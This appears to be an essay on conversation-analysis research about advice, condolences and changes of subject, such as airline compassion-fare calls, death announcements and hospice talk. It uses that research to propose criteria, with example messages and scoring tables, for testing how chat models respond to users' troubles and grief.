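Advisers quite often try again when someone refuses their advice. *The pursuit of advice on US peer telephone helplines* (2012) reports 32 such attempts among 188 pieces of advice, in 65 calls to four peer support lines. A chat model does the same when it answers every "I've tried that" with another suggestion, and it can continue indefinitely.

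### When the caller wants a ticket

Someone who rings a company for a service puts the listener in a different position. The son in Beach's cancer recordings was living in Texas and wanted to fly home to San Diego to see his mother. *Making the Case for Airline Compassion Fares* (Beach and Lockwood, 2003) follows his attempts to buy a ticket. His aunt, a flight attendant, had told him about "compassion fares", which he understood to be cheap, flexible tickets for people in his situation. He made six calls in about an hour. One reached a wrong number, and he hung up on another after four minutes of recorded messages. In the other four, which Beach and Lockwood analyse, he told the agents that he was a student with little money, that his mother was going to die, and that he needed to get home.

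| Airline | How the agent replied | What the son got |
|---|---|---|
| American | Asked whether he wanted to leave as soon as possible, then checked | The offer of a compassion fare |
| US Air | Explained that the only special fare was for funerals, and was sorry not to be able to help | Nothing |
| Continental | Asked how soon he wanted to travel and passed him to a manager, who said the only special fare was for funerals and thanked him for calling | Nothing |
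| Southwest | Had no compassion fare, but quoted the ordinary price and suggested trying a rival airline | A round trip that he reckoned was $70 cheaper than American's |

None of the agents offered personal sympathy. The US Air agent came closest, explaining that "unfortunately" the fare applied only after someone had died, but the apology that followed was for being unable to help.

Beach and Lockwood regard this kind of gap between what callers need and what agents do as normal. Agents handle many calls and can offer only what the company sells, so to them the caller's crisis is the next problem in a series. The son seems to have seen it much the same way, since he thanked the agents who turned him down and told the one at US Air that it was all right.

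He did leave openings for sympathy, though. When he heard that US Air's fare was for funerals, he remarked that the funeral wouldn't happen until after he got there. Beach and Lockwood hear frustration in this, and also a chance for the agent to sympathise. At Continental, after listening to a recording that advertised holidays while he was on hold, he told the manager that he had received "this wonderful phone call" saying his mother was probably going to die. An agent's silence may be normal, but it may not be what the caller would have liked best.

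His mother's illness was also part of his case for a discounted fare. Beach and Lockwood show him turning earlier conversations with his parents into a set of points, which he delivered more smoothly with each call. By the time he called Southwest, he was nearly reciting a list. Someone who mentions a dying parent because it may qualify them for a discount has not necessarily begun a troubles-telling, and may not want to.

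A chat model asked for a fare is in roughly the same position as the agents. The calls are good evidence that its reply should focus on the fare, but weaker evidence that it shouldn't mention the mother, because the agents had other callers waiting and a model can write "I'm sorry about your mother" without delaying anyone. It should say little more than that. The mother lived for another six weeks, so "sorry for your loss" would have been wrong as well as clumsy.

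One man's calls in the late 1980s can't establish what most customers want, but they do show that practical help can take account of someone's circumstances. The Southwest agent offered no comfort, but sent a possible customer to a competitor because he might get a better price there. A sympathetic reply that left him without a fare would have served him worse.

### Calls that are partly both

Some callers have an official task to complete and are also supposed to be caring. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact tracers in Belgian call centres rang people who had tested positive, told them how to isolate and asked whom they had met. *Transformative practice and its interactional challenges in COVID-19 telephone contact tracing* (Slembrouck, Vandenbroucke and colleagues, 2023) examines 220 of these calls in Flanders. The health agency had told the tracers to put care first, but they had a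 long script and little training in how to respond to feelings.

One tracer rang an elderly woman who had recently lost her husband and was in a dispute with neighbours whose building work had damaged her home. The tracer put the script aside and listened, mostly replying just "yes" or "no". When the woman said it wasn't the end of the world and her voice cracked, the tracer agreed but said it wasn't pleasant either. They spent more than half of the 35-minute call on her troubles. Slembrouck and colleagues found the call almost unique, since nearly all the others followed the script much more closely.

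Another woman explained that she had met people on the Saturday because someone had run into her car outside her home. The tracer said "okay", noted that everyone had kept their distance, and later asked whether she had been to a party. Audibly frustrated, she said that parties weren't allowed and that she had been careful for a year because she was a high-risk patient. The tracer replied that this was great. Slembrouck and colleagues observe that a high-risk patient needed tailored advice. The tracer didn't ask about her risk, so ignoring what she said about herself also made the practical help worse.

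A tracer can also respond to a feeling and get it wrong. One patient's colleagues had been surprised that someone so careful could catch the virus, and the patient found it "a bit unfortunate". The tracer described a couple who had shut themselves away for about eight months and caught it anyway, and said there was no need to feel guilty. In the exchange that Slembrouck and colleagues print, the patient does not mention guilt. They judge that the reply played down the feeling and prioritised the official message over it.

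Feo (2012), in *Asymmetry in interaction on a men's relationship counselling helpline*, analysed 169 calls to MensLine Australia, a service that aims both to let men talk about their relationships and to help them find solutions. When callers said they wanted advice, the counsellors accepted that as reason enough for the call. Callers who told the story of a problem were harder to deal with, because the counsellors kept trying to turn to solutions and the callers routinely resisted. Most of the men seemed to have rung to talk to someone. Feo argues that the calls cast doubt on the common belief, which the helpline worked from, that men prefer practical solutions.

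Much of the difference between easy and difficult calls came from whether the caller had asked for advice. This helps testers because a request for advice is usually visible in a written message. Checking whether a user asked for advice is better than guessing from what men, or any other group of users, tend to want.

### Whether sympathy should come before advice

*When Should Advice Be Given* (Feng, 2014) tested a sequence in which the helper first gives emotional support, then asks about and analyses the problem, and only then advises. The support is meant to ease the person's distress, and the questions make the helper less likely to suggest something that doesn't fit or that the person has already tried.

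The study involved 572 students in the United States and 540 in China. Each read, and imagined being in, a conversation with a friend about either a failed exam or a badly paid part-time job. Feng wrote eleven versions of each conversation. Six contained support, questions and advice in different orders, four paired advice with either support or questions, and one had advice alone. This let Feng separate the effect of order from the effect of including more support. In both countries, students rated the advice more highly, and were more inclined to follow it, when it came after both support and questions.

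The American students valued support or questions alongside the advice more than the Chinese students did. People who saw themselves as more independent also valued these additions more, whichever country they came from. A test for a model used worldwide should therefore not assume that everyone values a sympathetic opening equally.

The failed exam in Feng's study is close to Katharine's situation, and Jenny left out the support and most of the questions. Ida's case is harder to explain because she followed roughly the recommended order, showing that she understood, discussing why Thomas was upset and then giving her advice, and Jessie still resisted. Feng's students may have responded differently because they were judging written advice, which could not interrupt them while they talked about their own troubles. Jessie may also have resisted the advice without resenting it, if she was glad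 of the call but had no use for the advice.

Research on real conversations gives some support to the idea that the way advice is handled matters. *Advice in Interaction* (2019) coded conversations between friends and asked 165 people who had received advice what they thought of it. The advice, planning and requests in the conversation all affected their judgements. *Paths of Resistance* (2016) examined 48 conversations between student friends, chosen because the recipients had been less satisfied with the advice than others in a larger study. It describes four courses that such conversations take: the recipient keeps resisting, the adviser keeps pressing, the recipient resists irrationally, or the two disagree about what the problem is. The researchers hold both sides responsible for the dissatisfaction, so Jenny may not be the only one at fault. Because of how the conversations were chosen,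 the study can't show how often advice goes wrong.

*Identifying sequences of advice-giving in online military discussion forums* looked at 916 supportive messages on twelve forums, and only 1 per cent followed Feng's order of support, then analysis, then advice. This may be partly because someone writing a single post can't ask a question and wait for the answer before advising. But people who used sad language were less likely to get advice alone and more likely to get emotional support at the start. Biscuit's owner, who uses no sad words, might have been less likely to get that support.

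A chat model can ask a question before it helps, but this delays the parent who wants an email at seven in the morning. Asking first is justified only if the answer would change the help a good deal. In this case, the model can write the email and mention that it has left the baby out.

### A criterion of order

Based on these findings, a tester can judge each reply on what comes first and whether it still answers the practical request. As with directness, the tester should decide the right order for each message before reading any replies.

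| Message | What should come first | What else the reply needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The baby's screamed since two and I'm wrecked. Can you write my boss an email saying I'll be in at eleven?" | A few words about the night | The finished email |
| "Accountancy results came. Very bad. I've stopped crying, at least." | A response to the news | Nothing, though it may offer help |
| "My mother's dying and I need to get home. Do you do compassion fares?" | Either the answer or a few words about the mother | The fare, or somewhere else to try |
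| "The hospital's told us to come now. Is the 7.14 running?" | The train | Nothing |
| "I was widowed in 2009. Which box do I tick for marital status?" | The box | Nothing |

For the first message, a reply that says "That's a brutal night. Here's the email" and includes a usable email passes both parts. A warm paragraph that ends by asking how the parent is coping, with no email, fails the second part. So does an email that leaves out eleven o'clock. Evaluators can catch such slips by comparing the reply with the model's answer to the plain half of a matched pair, because sympathy shouldn't reduce the help the user gets.

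If the model writes the email and then adds "Hope tonight's quieter", the order is reversed, but failing the reply for that would be too strict. Feng's results concern advice, and a requested email is not advice. The tester can record the order but fail only replies that put unrequested tips about the baby before the email.

The writer of the accountancy message doesn't ask for anything, so it matters more that sympathy comes before practical help. "Oh no. After all that work" is enough. The model might add, "I can look up resit dates if you ever want them", which leaves the choice with the writer. A reply that opens with the resit dates fails, even if they are accurate, and "You can just resit in June" repeats Jenny's reply. "I'm sorry. Do you know what you'll do now?" is harder to judge. It puts the sympathy first and lets the writer choose what to discuss, but the question may come too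 soon for someone who has only just stopped crying.

The last two messages in the table test whether a model offers unwanted sympathy. Someone hurrying to a hospital needs the train details in the first line, and a kind sentence above them gets in the way. The person filling in the form mentions a death from long ago because the form asks about it. Condolences would treat a factual answer as a personal disclosure, and the person would have to respond to the model's concern before continuing with the form.

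A model can also direct sympathy at the wrong person. A personal assistant who types "Client's father has died, please move Thursday's call to next week" needs a tactful message to the client, and probably no comforting. Some users say they want only the information, and a model should take them at their word. A model also doesn't need to repeat sympathy it has already given, so if the parent with the baby comes back at noon to ask how to unmute a video call, it should just explain how.

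## Replying to news of a death

Someone who mentions being widowed in 2009 while asking for help with a form doesn't need condolences, but someone who reports a recent death usually expects a response. In *The structure of death announcements*, a conversation-analytic study of phone calls, Holt (1993) found that these exchanges follow a surprisingly uniform pattern. One speaker announces the death, and both speakers at first treat it as bad news. Their remarks often grow more positive until they reach what Holt calls a "bright side sequence", in which both take an openly positive view. After that they tend to leave the subject.

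*Figures of speech* (Drew and Holt, 1998) reproduces a call in which Lesley tells her mother that a man they knew has died suddenly that week, and that he was still working. She adds that he was seventy-nine. Her mother says "My word" and makes a small joke about the real workers they have down there. Lesley explains that he was the buyer for the only horsehair factory left in England and concludes, "So he had a good innings, didn't he." Her mother agrees and says "Marvellous", and Lesley moves on to the very good evening she had on Saturday.

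### Who looks on the bright side first

In this call Lesley, who had brought the news, turned the conversation to something cheerful. Her mother's joke was cheerful too, but it built on Lesley's earlier remark that the man was still working at his age. The father in *Managing Optimism*, Beach's study of a family's recorded calls about cancer, also made the turn himself. He tells his son how much pain the mother is in, and the son says a quiet "Mmm wow". The father then says that two nice things did happen to her that day, including a visit from an old friend.

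Holt describes the bright side as something the speakers work out together, and two calls are too few to show how often the teller leads. But in both calls the teller raised the bright side first, and a chat model that opens with "At least he had a long life" does it for them. Speakers so often mention a bright side just before changing the subject that the remark may also sound like an attempt to move on.

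Another reason for caution is that Holt had only ten death announcements, all made to someone who was not particularly close to the person who had died. *Between Dad and Son* (Beach, 2002) quotes Holt's warning that none of the dead were under sixty. The bright sides in those calls were that the person had worked until the end, had died peacefully after a long illness, or had been able to say goodbye. Few of these would comfort the parent of a six-year-old. Unlike Lesley, many users who tell a model about a death have lost someone close to them, and they may never reach a bright side.

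### Taking in the news

As Beach sets it out, the sociologist Douglas Maynard's basic sequence for delivering and receiving good or bad news has four steps: an announcement, a response, an elaboration and an assessment. In one example, a caller reports that an acquaintance, Gay Martin, is out of hospital. The other person says "Is she", hears that she probably has cancer, and only then gives a sad, drawn-out "well". The first response is small because there is more to come. A user often types the announcement and the details in one message, so a model has to respond and assess in a single reply, such as "Oh no, I'm so sorry".

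Some people never say outright that someone has died. *On an actual virtual servo mechanism for guessing bad news* describes how the bearer of bad news can give clues that lead the other person to say it first. A user might write, "The hospice rang at four this morning. Can you help me cancel Dad's chiropodist?" Most readers would take this to mean that Dad has died. Replying "I'm so sorry about your dad" shows that the model has understood this too, and it would still be appropriate if he were alive but much worse, when "I'm sorry for your loss" would be dreadful.

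A user may be troubled even if their message is flat. Maynard observed that people tend to be stoical when they receive bad news that affects them directly. The same is probably true of some people who pass on such news, such as a user who writes, "Mum died Thursday. How many copies of the death certificate do I need?"

Maynard's work is also useful when a user asks for help breaking the news. In a study of more than 100 accounts of receiving bad news, Maynard found that people took the news in better when they were given some warning than when the teller stalled or was blunt. A draft message to a brother overseas could therefore begin "I've got some very sad news about Dad", as long as the next sentence gives the news.

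### How the death comes up

"Mum died this morning" is a first announcement. If the user asks for nothing, the message is only about the death and the reply should be too, though it can be very short.

People who mention a death in passing are explaining a request. Biscuit's owner, for example, wanted to stop the dog food. Beach and Lockwood note that airline agents take thousands of calls a year from people who need to travel because a relative is dying or has died. A few words of sympathy are enough for any of these people.

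How long ago a death happened doesn't determine whether a model should respond to the loss. An old loss may be just a fact about someone's life, as it was for the widowed person with the form. But a user who writes "She'd have been thirty today" has made the loss the subject, so it calls for a response even if the death was twenty years ago.

### What bereaved people object to

Calderwood and Alberton (2022), in *Consoling the Bereaved*, interviewed 20 parents in Windsor, Ontario, who had lost a child, and 11 people who provided services to bereaved families. All of them brought up "stupid" or "insensitive" things that people had said.

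Some of these remarks explained the death, such as "God wanted another angel". Others suggested a replacement ("You can have another baby") or implied a deadline for grief ("It's been six months, aren't you better yet?"). Parents also disliked advice, such as "get involved in something", and comparisons, such as "I know what you're going through 'cause I lost my mother". Most of these remarks were probably attempts to point out a bright side, and the parents knew people meant well.

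Bereaved parents also minded silence. One parent said people didn't acknowledge that the child had existed. Helpful responses were often practical or nearly wordless. Friends brought soup, and a nurse held one parent and let them cry.

*Etiquette in the Context of Death and Dying* (Dayes, Keenan and colleagues, 2023) reports similar complaints from 11 interviews, mostly with people who had lost adults or pets. Some were caught off guard when others who knew about a death didn't mention it, and one participant, Faye, lost a friendship over it. Clara, whose friend had died in a homicide, found that people asked "what happened" because they wanted the story. Participants also objected to being told what to do, such as to sue the hospital.

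Clara always wanted people to acknowledge the loss, even if it was awkward or upsetting, but Faye did not want messages about the death while at work. A model used at work can't determine which a user would prefer, so there is good reason to keep the acknowledgement short and to drop the subject if the user does.

People also notice when others judge how much their loss should matter. In *Bereavement and support in the conduct of everyday life*, bereaved people with experience of drug use say others overlooked or underestimated their loss, sometimes because they did not recognise the relationship. Dayes and colleagues heard similar accounts about pets. One participant's father thought a man in his sixties would never grieve for a dog, and another participant kept quiet about a dog's death because he expected people to judge him. So "I'm sorry about Biscuit" is better than "I'm sorry, I know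 pets can feel like family", which casts doubt on the grief by excusing it.

### Whether "I'm sorry for your loss" is enough

Calderwood and Alberton examined 170 Hallmark sympathy cards to look for a source of the hurtful remarks. Some form of "sympathy" appeared 77 times and "sorry" 17 times, but "death" and "died" never appeared. Several cards implied that the sadness would be over within days, and only six passages recognised that grief can take a long time. The researchers connect this with remarks about getting over it, although their study can't show that anyone picked up such a remark from a card. Advice, which the parents particularly disliked, was rare in the cards.

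The cards offer some support for the stock phrase "I'm sorry for your loss." It is close to what people conventionally send, so a reader recognises it at once as a condolence and doesn't have to do anything about it. None of the remarks that Calderwood and Alberton quote as hurtful is a plain expression of sorrow. Having few words is also normal. In fifteen passages, the card writers said there were no words. The son in Beach's recordings told his mother he didn't know what to say when she gave him her prognosis, and she agreed that there was nothing to say.

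However, Calderwood and Alberton cite several earlier studies in which bereaved people listed clichés among the things that hurt. The cards show what a company sells, which may not be what comforts a bereaved person. The phrase also fits any death, so it doesn't show that the writer has taken in anything about this one. A friend who sends a stock phrase has at least made the effort to write, whereas a model's reply takes it no effort.

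On balance, the phrase seems a fitting minimum. It is enough when someone mentions a death alongside a request, but it is a thin reply to someone who has written three paragraphs about a sister, and a tester could reasonably mark it as a weak pass. "I'm so sorry about your sister" would be much better without being longer.

### Models and grieving users

Current models are more likely to make mistakes after a good beginning, and they rarely say anything as crude as "get over it". *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a test conversation between Claude Opus 4.5 and a father whose baby had died three months before. The model told him "That was your baby too" and said he didn't have to apologise for his grief, but then it asked how he and his partner were doing with each other.

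He answered that even this question made him feel he was supposed to talk about how he was showing up for her. "I just wanted someone to say I lost him too." The model had already said almost exactly that, but its question moved the conversation back to his duties as a partner. When the model dropped the question and said "You lost him too", he thanked it and told it the baby's name, which he hadn't said aloud in weeks. One conversation proves little about how often this happens, but it shows why testers should read a whole reply before scoring it, since a tester who stopped after the first few sentences would have given this one full marks.

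Another mistake is to treat ordinary grief as a condition. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that models recommend, lists replies about uncomplicated bereavement in which models brought up therapy for complicated grief. Grok 4.6 suggested elements of this therapy to a patient as "especially useful if waves feel overwhelming", though such waves are common after a death. Dayes and colleagues cite an estimate that 9.8 per cent of bereaved people have prolonged grief disorder, the diagnosis for grief that stays too intense for too long. The audit dealt with requests for help, where therapy is at least relevant. Mentioning it to someone who is cancelling a dead parent's phone contract would suggest that something is wrong with them.

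Older and smaller models did worse. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) examined replies from versions of Llama and Mistral fine-tuned on supportive conversations. In the worst cases, more than half the replies contained language that minimised the problem. However, an automatic classifier labelled the replies, and it was less confident about replies to grief than about replies to requests for advice. Testers who score condolences automatically will probably have the same difficulty.

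### Where prayer is the condolence

Holt's callers spoke English, and Dayes and colleagues interviewed only people from countries they describe as Western. In *Perceptions of child death in Jigawa State, Nigeria*, Andersen, Shittu and colleagues (2022) describe different expectations in a poor and mostly Muslim part of the country. They held group discussions with 20 women and interviewed six imams. The women regarded prayer as the proper way to offer condolences. "Too much talking is not good," one of them said, and others discouraged crying and lamentation.

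Despite this restraint, the women associated a child's death with pain and sadness, and thought the grief equal to that for an adult. In separate interviews with 42 people, mostly mothers, who had cared for a child who died, the interviewers saw signs of distress in 13 cases. Nobody cried, and the usual sign was a long silence.

A remark that hurt parents in Ontario could therefore comfort parents in Jigawa. "It was God's will" is on the Canadian list of insensitive things to say, but several of the Nigerian women described death as an act of God. Many of the Canadian parents would have welcomed an invitation to talk about their child for as long as they liked, but the same invitation might seem improper in Jigawa. The two groups overlap in one respect. The women in Jigawa said it was unacceptable to ask what had killed a child, and some of the Ontario parents also resented blunt questions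 about what had happened.

A model can't safely guess a user's religion from a name or a country. Calderwood and Alberton advise people to use less religious language when they don't know what the bereaved person believes, and a model can do the same until the user brings up religion. If a user then asks for prayers, the model can reply "May God grant her peace", but "I'll pray for her tonight" would promise something the model isn't going to do.

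### A criterion for condolences

A reply passes if it acknowledges the death in proportion to how the user raised it, does what the user asked, and does not introduce a bright side, religious belief, comparison or cause of death before the user does. Several replies can meet this standard, so a tester should write down more than one acceptable reply for each message.

| Message | Replies that pass | A reply that fails |
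|---|---|---|
| "Mum died this morning." | "Oh no. I'm so sorry." Or "I'm so sorry about your mum. If I can help with anything today, tell me." | "I'm sorry. At least she's at peace now." |
| "My aunt's died, so I can't make the dentist on Friday. Can you write to them?" | "I'm sorry for your loss" or "Sorry about your aunt", followed by the email | Three sentences about the stages of grief, followed by the email |
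| "Grandad's gone. Ninety-three, and out on his bike on Sunday!" | "I'm sorry. On his bike at ninety-three!" Or "I'm so sorry about your grandad." | "I'm sorry. How did he die?" |
| "My father returned to Allah last night. Please pray for him." | "I'm so sorry. May Allah have mercy on him." Or "I'm so sorry about your father." | "I'm sorry. It will help to cry and talk about him." |
| "I lost my dad in 2011 and never learned to bleed a radiator. How do I do it?" | The steps, with or without a friendly word | Condolences that treat the death as recent |

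The reply about the dentist should normally fail if it contains only the email, because bereaved people complain when others don't acknowledge the death. It can pass if the user wants only the task done or has already had condolences.

"I'm sorry. Were you close?" is harder to score. Some people would take it as an invitation to talk about the aunt, and others as a question about whether they are entitled to be upset. A tester could accept it when the user's message is only about the aunt, and mark it down when it delays something the user has asked for.

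## Changing the subject after a trouble

Conversations about a trouble rarely stay on it until the end, and almost any new subject can seem to belittle it. If Biscuit's owner tells a friend what happened to the dog on Tuesday and the friend replies with news of a new sofa, the friend seems to be treating the sofa as equally important. The owner's grief could look shallow too if the owner went straight from the dog to a sofa.

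*On stepwise transition from talk about a trouble to inappropriately next-positioned matters* (Jefferson, 1984) examines how people move from talking about a trouble to subjects that would jar if they came directly after it, such as an enjoyable evening. People change the subject in steps, so that the pleasant subject doesn't directly follow the trouble.

### Five moves away from a trouble

Yang (2019), in *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation*, divides Jefferson's account into five moves. First, the teller sums up the heart of the trouble. The teller then turns to a side matter connected with it. The listener takes up the side matter, perhaps by asking about it, so it temporarily becomes the subject. The listener then makes a pivotal remark, which leads to the fifth move, a report of something pleasant. Drew and Holt, in *Idiomatic Expressions as Topical Pivots*, explain that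 a pivotal remark is linked to what came before but has what Jefferson called "independent topical potential", meaning that people could go on to discuss it for its own sake.

In one of Jefferson's examples, a woman has been complaining to a friend that she couldn't go typing. She then says the roads were so bad that she had doubts about driving to another town. The friend asks whether they were very bad. The woman says not really, but you have to be "that little bit" more careful. The friend remarks that it's "that little bit" warmer tonight. Her remark follows from the state of the roads and repeats the woman's words, but it brings them to the weather, which can lead to almost any other topic.

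The order matters to a tester because the teller makes the first two moves. Her friend waits until she has changed the subject from the typing to the roads, and then helps her continue.

Yang found the same five moves in three calls that were not about troubles. In one, a mother and daughter move from a hailstorm to late flowers, manure, the man who will mix more of it when he comes home, and finally the nuisance of getting up early to travel. The mother sums up the weather, but the daughter turns to the flowers, so either person may start the move away from a harmless subject. The moves are also rather loosely defined, so an analyst who knows where a conversation ended up could probably find a side matter and a pivot in most conversations.

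### Abrupt changes and endings

People also change the subject abruptly, with no link to what came before. Yang observes that speakers who announce such a change, for instance with "anyway", usually go on to their own news, while those who don't announce it often ask about the other person's life. For example, a mother and daughter have finished talking about cushion covers, so neither minds when the mother asks, "Are you teaching this week?"

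Some apparent changes of subject are returns to something unresolved. Yang recounts a call in which someone asks to borrow a BB gun. After a long discussion of which gun the caller wants and why, the gun's owner agrees to lend a good one. The request was still unanswered, so the answer needed no introduction. Similarly, a model that goes from "I'm sorry about Biscuit" to the cancellation steps is answering a question Biscuit's owner has already asked.

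Ending a conversation is a different task from changing the subject. Schegloff and Sacks argue in *Opening up Closings* that speakers have to arrive together at a point where neither is expected to say more, which they usually do by exchanging goodbyes. Someone who just stops talking may seem angry, brusque or piqued. A chat user can presumably stop without giving offence, since no one is waiting for a reply. A model can't end the chat, but its reply can sound like an attempt to. For example, "Take care of yourself, and remember I'm always here" is a goodbye, which is an odd reply to someone who has only just mentioned a redundancy.

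### Summing up with a saying

A speaker can end a subject by summing it up with a figurative expression, as Lesley did when she said the horsehair buyer had had "a good innings". Drew and Holt collected about 200 such expressions, mostly from some 35 hours of British and American phone calls. In the clearest pattern, one speaker summed up with a figurative expression, the other briefly agreed, the first sometimes agreed in return, and then one of them raised a new subject.

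In one call, Ann describes how hard it is to clean her double-glazed windows and says, "You can't win really." Her friend answers "No" and then "Oh no". Ann says "No" too, and asks whether the friend has been to school that morning.

Drew and Holt explain that a saying like Ann's covers the whole subject and adds no new detail for the listener to take up. The friend could still have asked about the windows, but she only agreed, which let the subject end. In another call, both speakers begin a new subject at the same moment after an exchange like this, which is good evidence that both thought the old one was over.

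Sympathy can serve as the agreement. When Gwen says that a woman they know must have come to the end of her tether and walked out, Lesley replies "Oh what a shame", Gwen agrees, and Lesley changes the subject. A similar phrase can draw out more of the story at the height of a troubles-telling, but after the teller has summed up, it can help them leave the subject.

People overwhelmingly used these sayings to sum up their own stories. A model that replies "When one door closes, another opens" when a user first mentions being made redundant is therefore taking over a role that is normally the teller's, and summing up a story the user hasn't told yet. The study started from the sayings and looked at what came next, so it can't show how many subjects end with one.

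A summary may fail to end the subject if the listener doesn't agree with it. Marylou wants to show some giftware to a women's committee and tells Claire that interest will "snowball". Claire says nothing, then only "Mm hm", so Marylou keeps arguing her case and tries a second saying. A model can cause the same problem by offering advice. If a user writes, "Four interviews, four noes. You can't win, can you?" and the model replies that there are several ways to improve their chances, it has disagreed with the summary. The user then has to defend the summary or accept the advice.

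A listener can also use a saying to turn the conversation to themselves. While Lottie is recalling a conversation about her marital problems, Emma says that every time you have these problems they get you farther and farther away, then moves on to "my situation", meaning her own marriage. The two subjects are closely related, so a tester who checked only for a smooth connection would give Emma full marks, even though she has dropped Lottie's problems.

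### Leaving talk about dying

Hospice staff regularly have to change the subject after very bad news. Anderson, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning out of prognostic talk in discussions with families of hospice patients*, analysed 20 conversations at a British hospice in which experienced clinicians told relatives or friends how long a dying patient was likely to live. In 11 of them, the family accepted the estimate, the clinician described what could be done to keep the patient comfortable, and the family agreed.

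One doctor told a daughter that her father would probably become disoriented and sleepy. She had been worrying about his disorientation for much of the conversation. The doctor continued, "now if he's more agitated with that we can give him medication", and the daughter joined in to finish the suggestion. The doctor's sentence changed the subject by linking the father's decline to something the staff could do about it.

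In eight other conversations, the family first raised a question or worry, and the clinician dealt with it before turning to the patient's comfort. One daughter asked what was happening inside the patient's body. The doctor paused many times while explaining and often said "kind of". When the doctor then talked about keeping the patient comfortable, the doctor's language became more certain and more personal, with the patient's name replacing "the body". In the remaining conversation, the doctor moved to end the discussion straight after the prognosis, which Anderson and colleagues treat as a departure from the norm.

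The clinicians changed the subject themselves, whereas Jefferson's listeners did so only after the teller had started to. But the clinicians waited until the family had taken in the news and had any questions answered, then turned to the same patient's care. In the recordings, families went along with this, though some may have wanted to discuss the prognosis for longer. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians rushed past prognosis to discuss treatment, and some families felt abandoned.

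Patients may also hint at dying without a discussion following. Pino, Land and Hoey (2024), in *Moving Towards (and Away From) Possible Discussions About Dying*, searched 85 recorded consultations at a large British hospice and found 90 remarks that patients or the people with them may have meant as references to decline or death. In nine cases, involving seven patients and seven relatives, a patient made the remark and the relative took the next full turn. Each time, what the relative said moved the conversation away from the subject.

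One patient, Jason, had a serious lung disease. A physiotherapist was advising him to spread out his morning activities so that he wouldn't end up with "nothing left" in his battery. "There'll be nothing left before long," Jason said, laughing and looking at his wife. She laughed slightly. He then said outright that he would be dead soon, and she contradicted him. This was the only one of the nine cases in which the patient made the hint explicit almost immediately.

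Pino and colleagues argue that the relatives were usually doing something of their own that fitted the conversation, and that the hint was lost as a side effect, not because the relatives were avoiding the subject. The researchers make no claim about whether the patients intended to hint. Nine cases are too few to show how relatives usually behave, but the distinction between what a speaker is trying to do and what results is useful for testing language models.

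Suppose a user with the same disease writes, "Can you plan me a morning that won't finish me off by ten? Not that there are many left, ha." A model might produce a sensible plan with plenty of rests and say nothing else. The plan fits the request, and the tester can't know whether the model was "avoiding" death, but can record that it didn't respond to the hint about having few mornings left. A reply such as "Then let's make them good ones. I've put a rest before the stairs" responds to the hint and leaves the user free to say more or discuss the stairs.

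### Who changes the subject in a chat

When a user changes the subject, the model should normally follow. Drew and Holt point out that speakers who start a new subject with "anyway" are telling the listener not to look for a connection with the old one. If someone has been writing about a row with their brother and then asks, "Anyway, what can I use instead of buttermilk?", the reply should be about buttermilk.

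The user may have had trouble leaving the subject, though. Schegloff (2009), in *A Practice for (Re-)Exiting a Sequence*, describes a call in which Annie, who recently found out that she is pregnant, reports how her father took the news. She says that he didn't say too much about it and later repeats this, which is one way of showing that a story is over. Charlene answers "Mm-hm", which invites more, so Annie has to carry on. She tries again, saying "So uhm", pausing for more than a second, and repeating that he didn't say too much. Charlene helps her finish only when Annie adds "which was good".

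In another call, Arthur describes his workplace to Rebecca, who says little in response. After trying several times to wind up, he breaks off mid-sentence to say that he has hummingbirds now. Rebecca says, "What?" Schegloff calls this an escape. Arthur wasn't telling a trouble, but a chat user who suddenly asks about buttermilk may be escaping too. A tester should look at the model's replies before the change of subject as well as the one after it.

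A model needs more care when it, rather than the user, changes the subject. A few kind words are not always enough to prepare for the change. Yang cites later work by Jefferson in which listeners gave the other person's subject "a merest nod" while starting on their own. Even a warm comment can be empty, as when one listener said "oh how really lovely" to someone who had just explained that it was too early to tell. A long comment can also change the subject, because it may grow vaguer until it has left the original subject altogether. For example, a five-paragraph reply that begins with the user's divorce and ends with the benefits of regular sleep has changed the subject, though no single sentence does so.

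Models often change the subject with a closing question or offer, because the user is then expected to answer, accept or refuse. When a model answers "My sister's stopped speaking to me" with "That hurts. Would you like help writing to her?", it acknowledges the trouble but also makes a letter the next subject. The same thing happened to the grieving father in the last section when the model asked about his partner.

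A model that ends every reply with a question or an offer makes it hard for the user to finish. If the user says "Anyway, I'll live" and the model asks what happened next, it invites more of a story the user has just ended. An offer such as "I can help with a letter if you ever want one" is easier to ignore than a question, although it becomes tiresome if it appears under every message. A tester can use a matched pair to check whether the model ends its replies this way out of habit.

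The last possibility is that the model returns to a trouble the user has left. After its answer about buttermilk, it adds, "And I hope you and your brother can work things out." The user had moved on and now has to respond to this or ignore it, though it may look attentive. There is better reason to return if the model cut the user off earlier, since a brief return can put that right, or if the trouble affects the new request. For example, if someone mentions a funeral on Friday and then asks for a revision timetable, the model should keep Friday free and can simply write, "I've left Friday clear."

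People also find it hard to move on from troubles that come up during practical business. Benwell and McCreaddie studied pre-operative assessments at a Scottish hospital, where nurses and patients usually moved easily between small talk and medical matters. Occasionally the small talk became a troubles-telling, which could disrupt the assessment and be hard to end. Testers should therefore expect some awkward replies and fail only those that leave the user worse off than a little awkwardness would.

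### A criterion for topic shifts

For each change of subject, a tester can check who started it, whether the model had acknowledged the trouble by then, and whether the new subject is connected to something the user has said or asked for. If the user changed the subject, the model passes by following. If the model changed it, the model passes only if it has acknowledged the trouble and the new subject is connected, which includes returning to a request the user is still waiting on. A model that returns to a trouble the user has left fails unless it is making up for an earlier lapse or the trouble affects the new request.

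Suppose a woman asks a model to write an advert for a single bed and adds, "It was my son's. He's gone to live with his dad." The model replies, "That can't be an easy one to sell," and writes the advert. She thanks it and says, "House is so quiet. Still, his dad's got a hot tub, and you can't compete with a hot tub!" The model answers, "You certainly can't! Would you like ideas for turning his room into an office?" She writes, "Maybe. How do I post a duvet to Leeds?" The model explains how to pack it and compare couriers, then asks, "How are you coping without your son?"

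| Change of subject | Who started it | Trouble acknowledged by then? | Connected? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the son to the advert | Model | Yes | Yes, she had asked for it | Pass |
| From the quiet house to an office | Model | No, only the joke | Yes, through the room | Fail |
| From the office to the duvet | User | Not the quiet house | Perhaps, if the duvet is his | Pass, because the model follows |
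| From the duvet back to the son | Model | Not the quiet house | Perhaps | Ambiguous |

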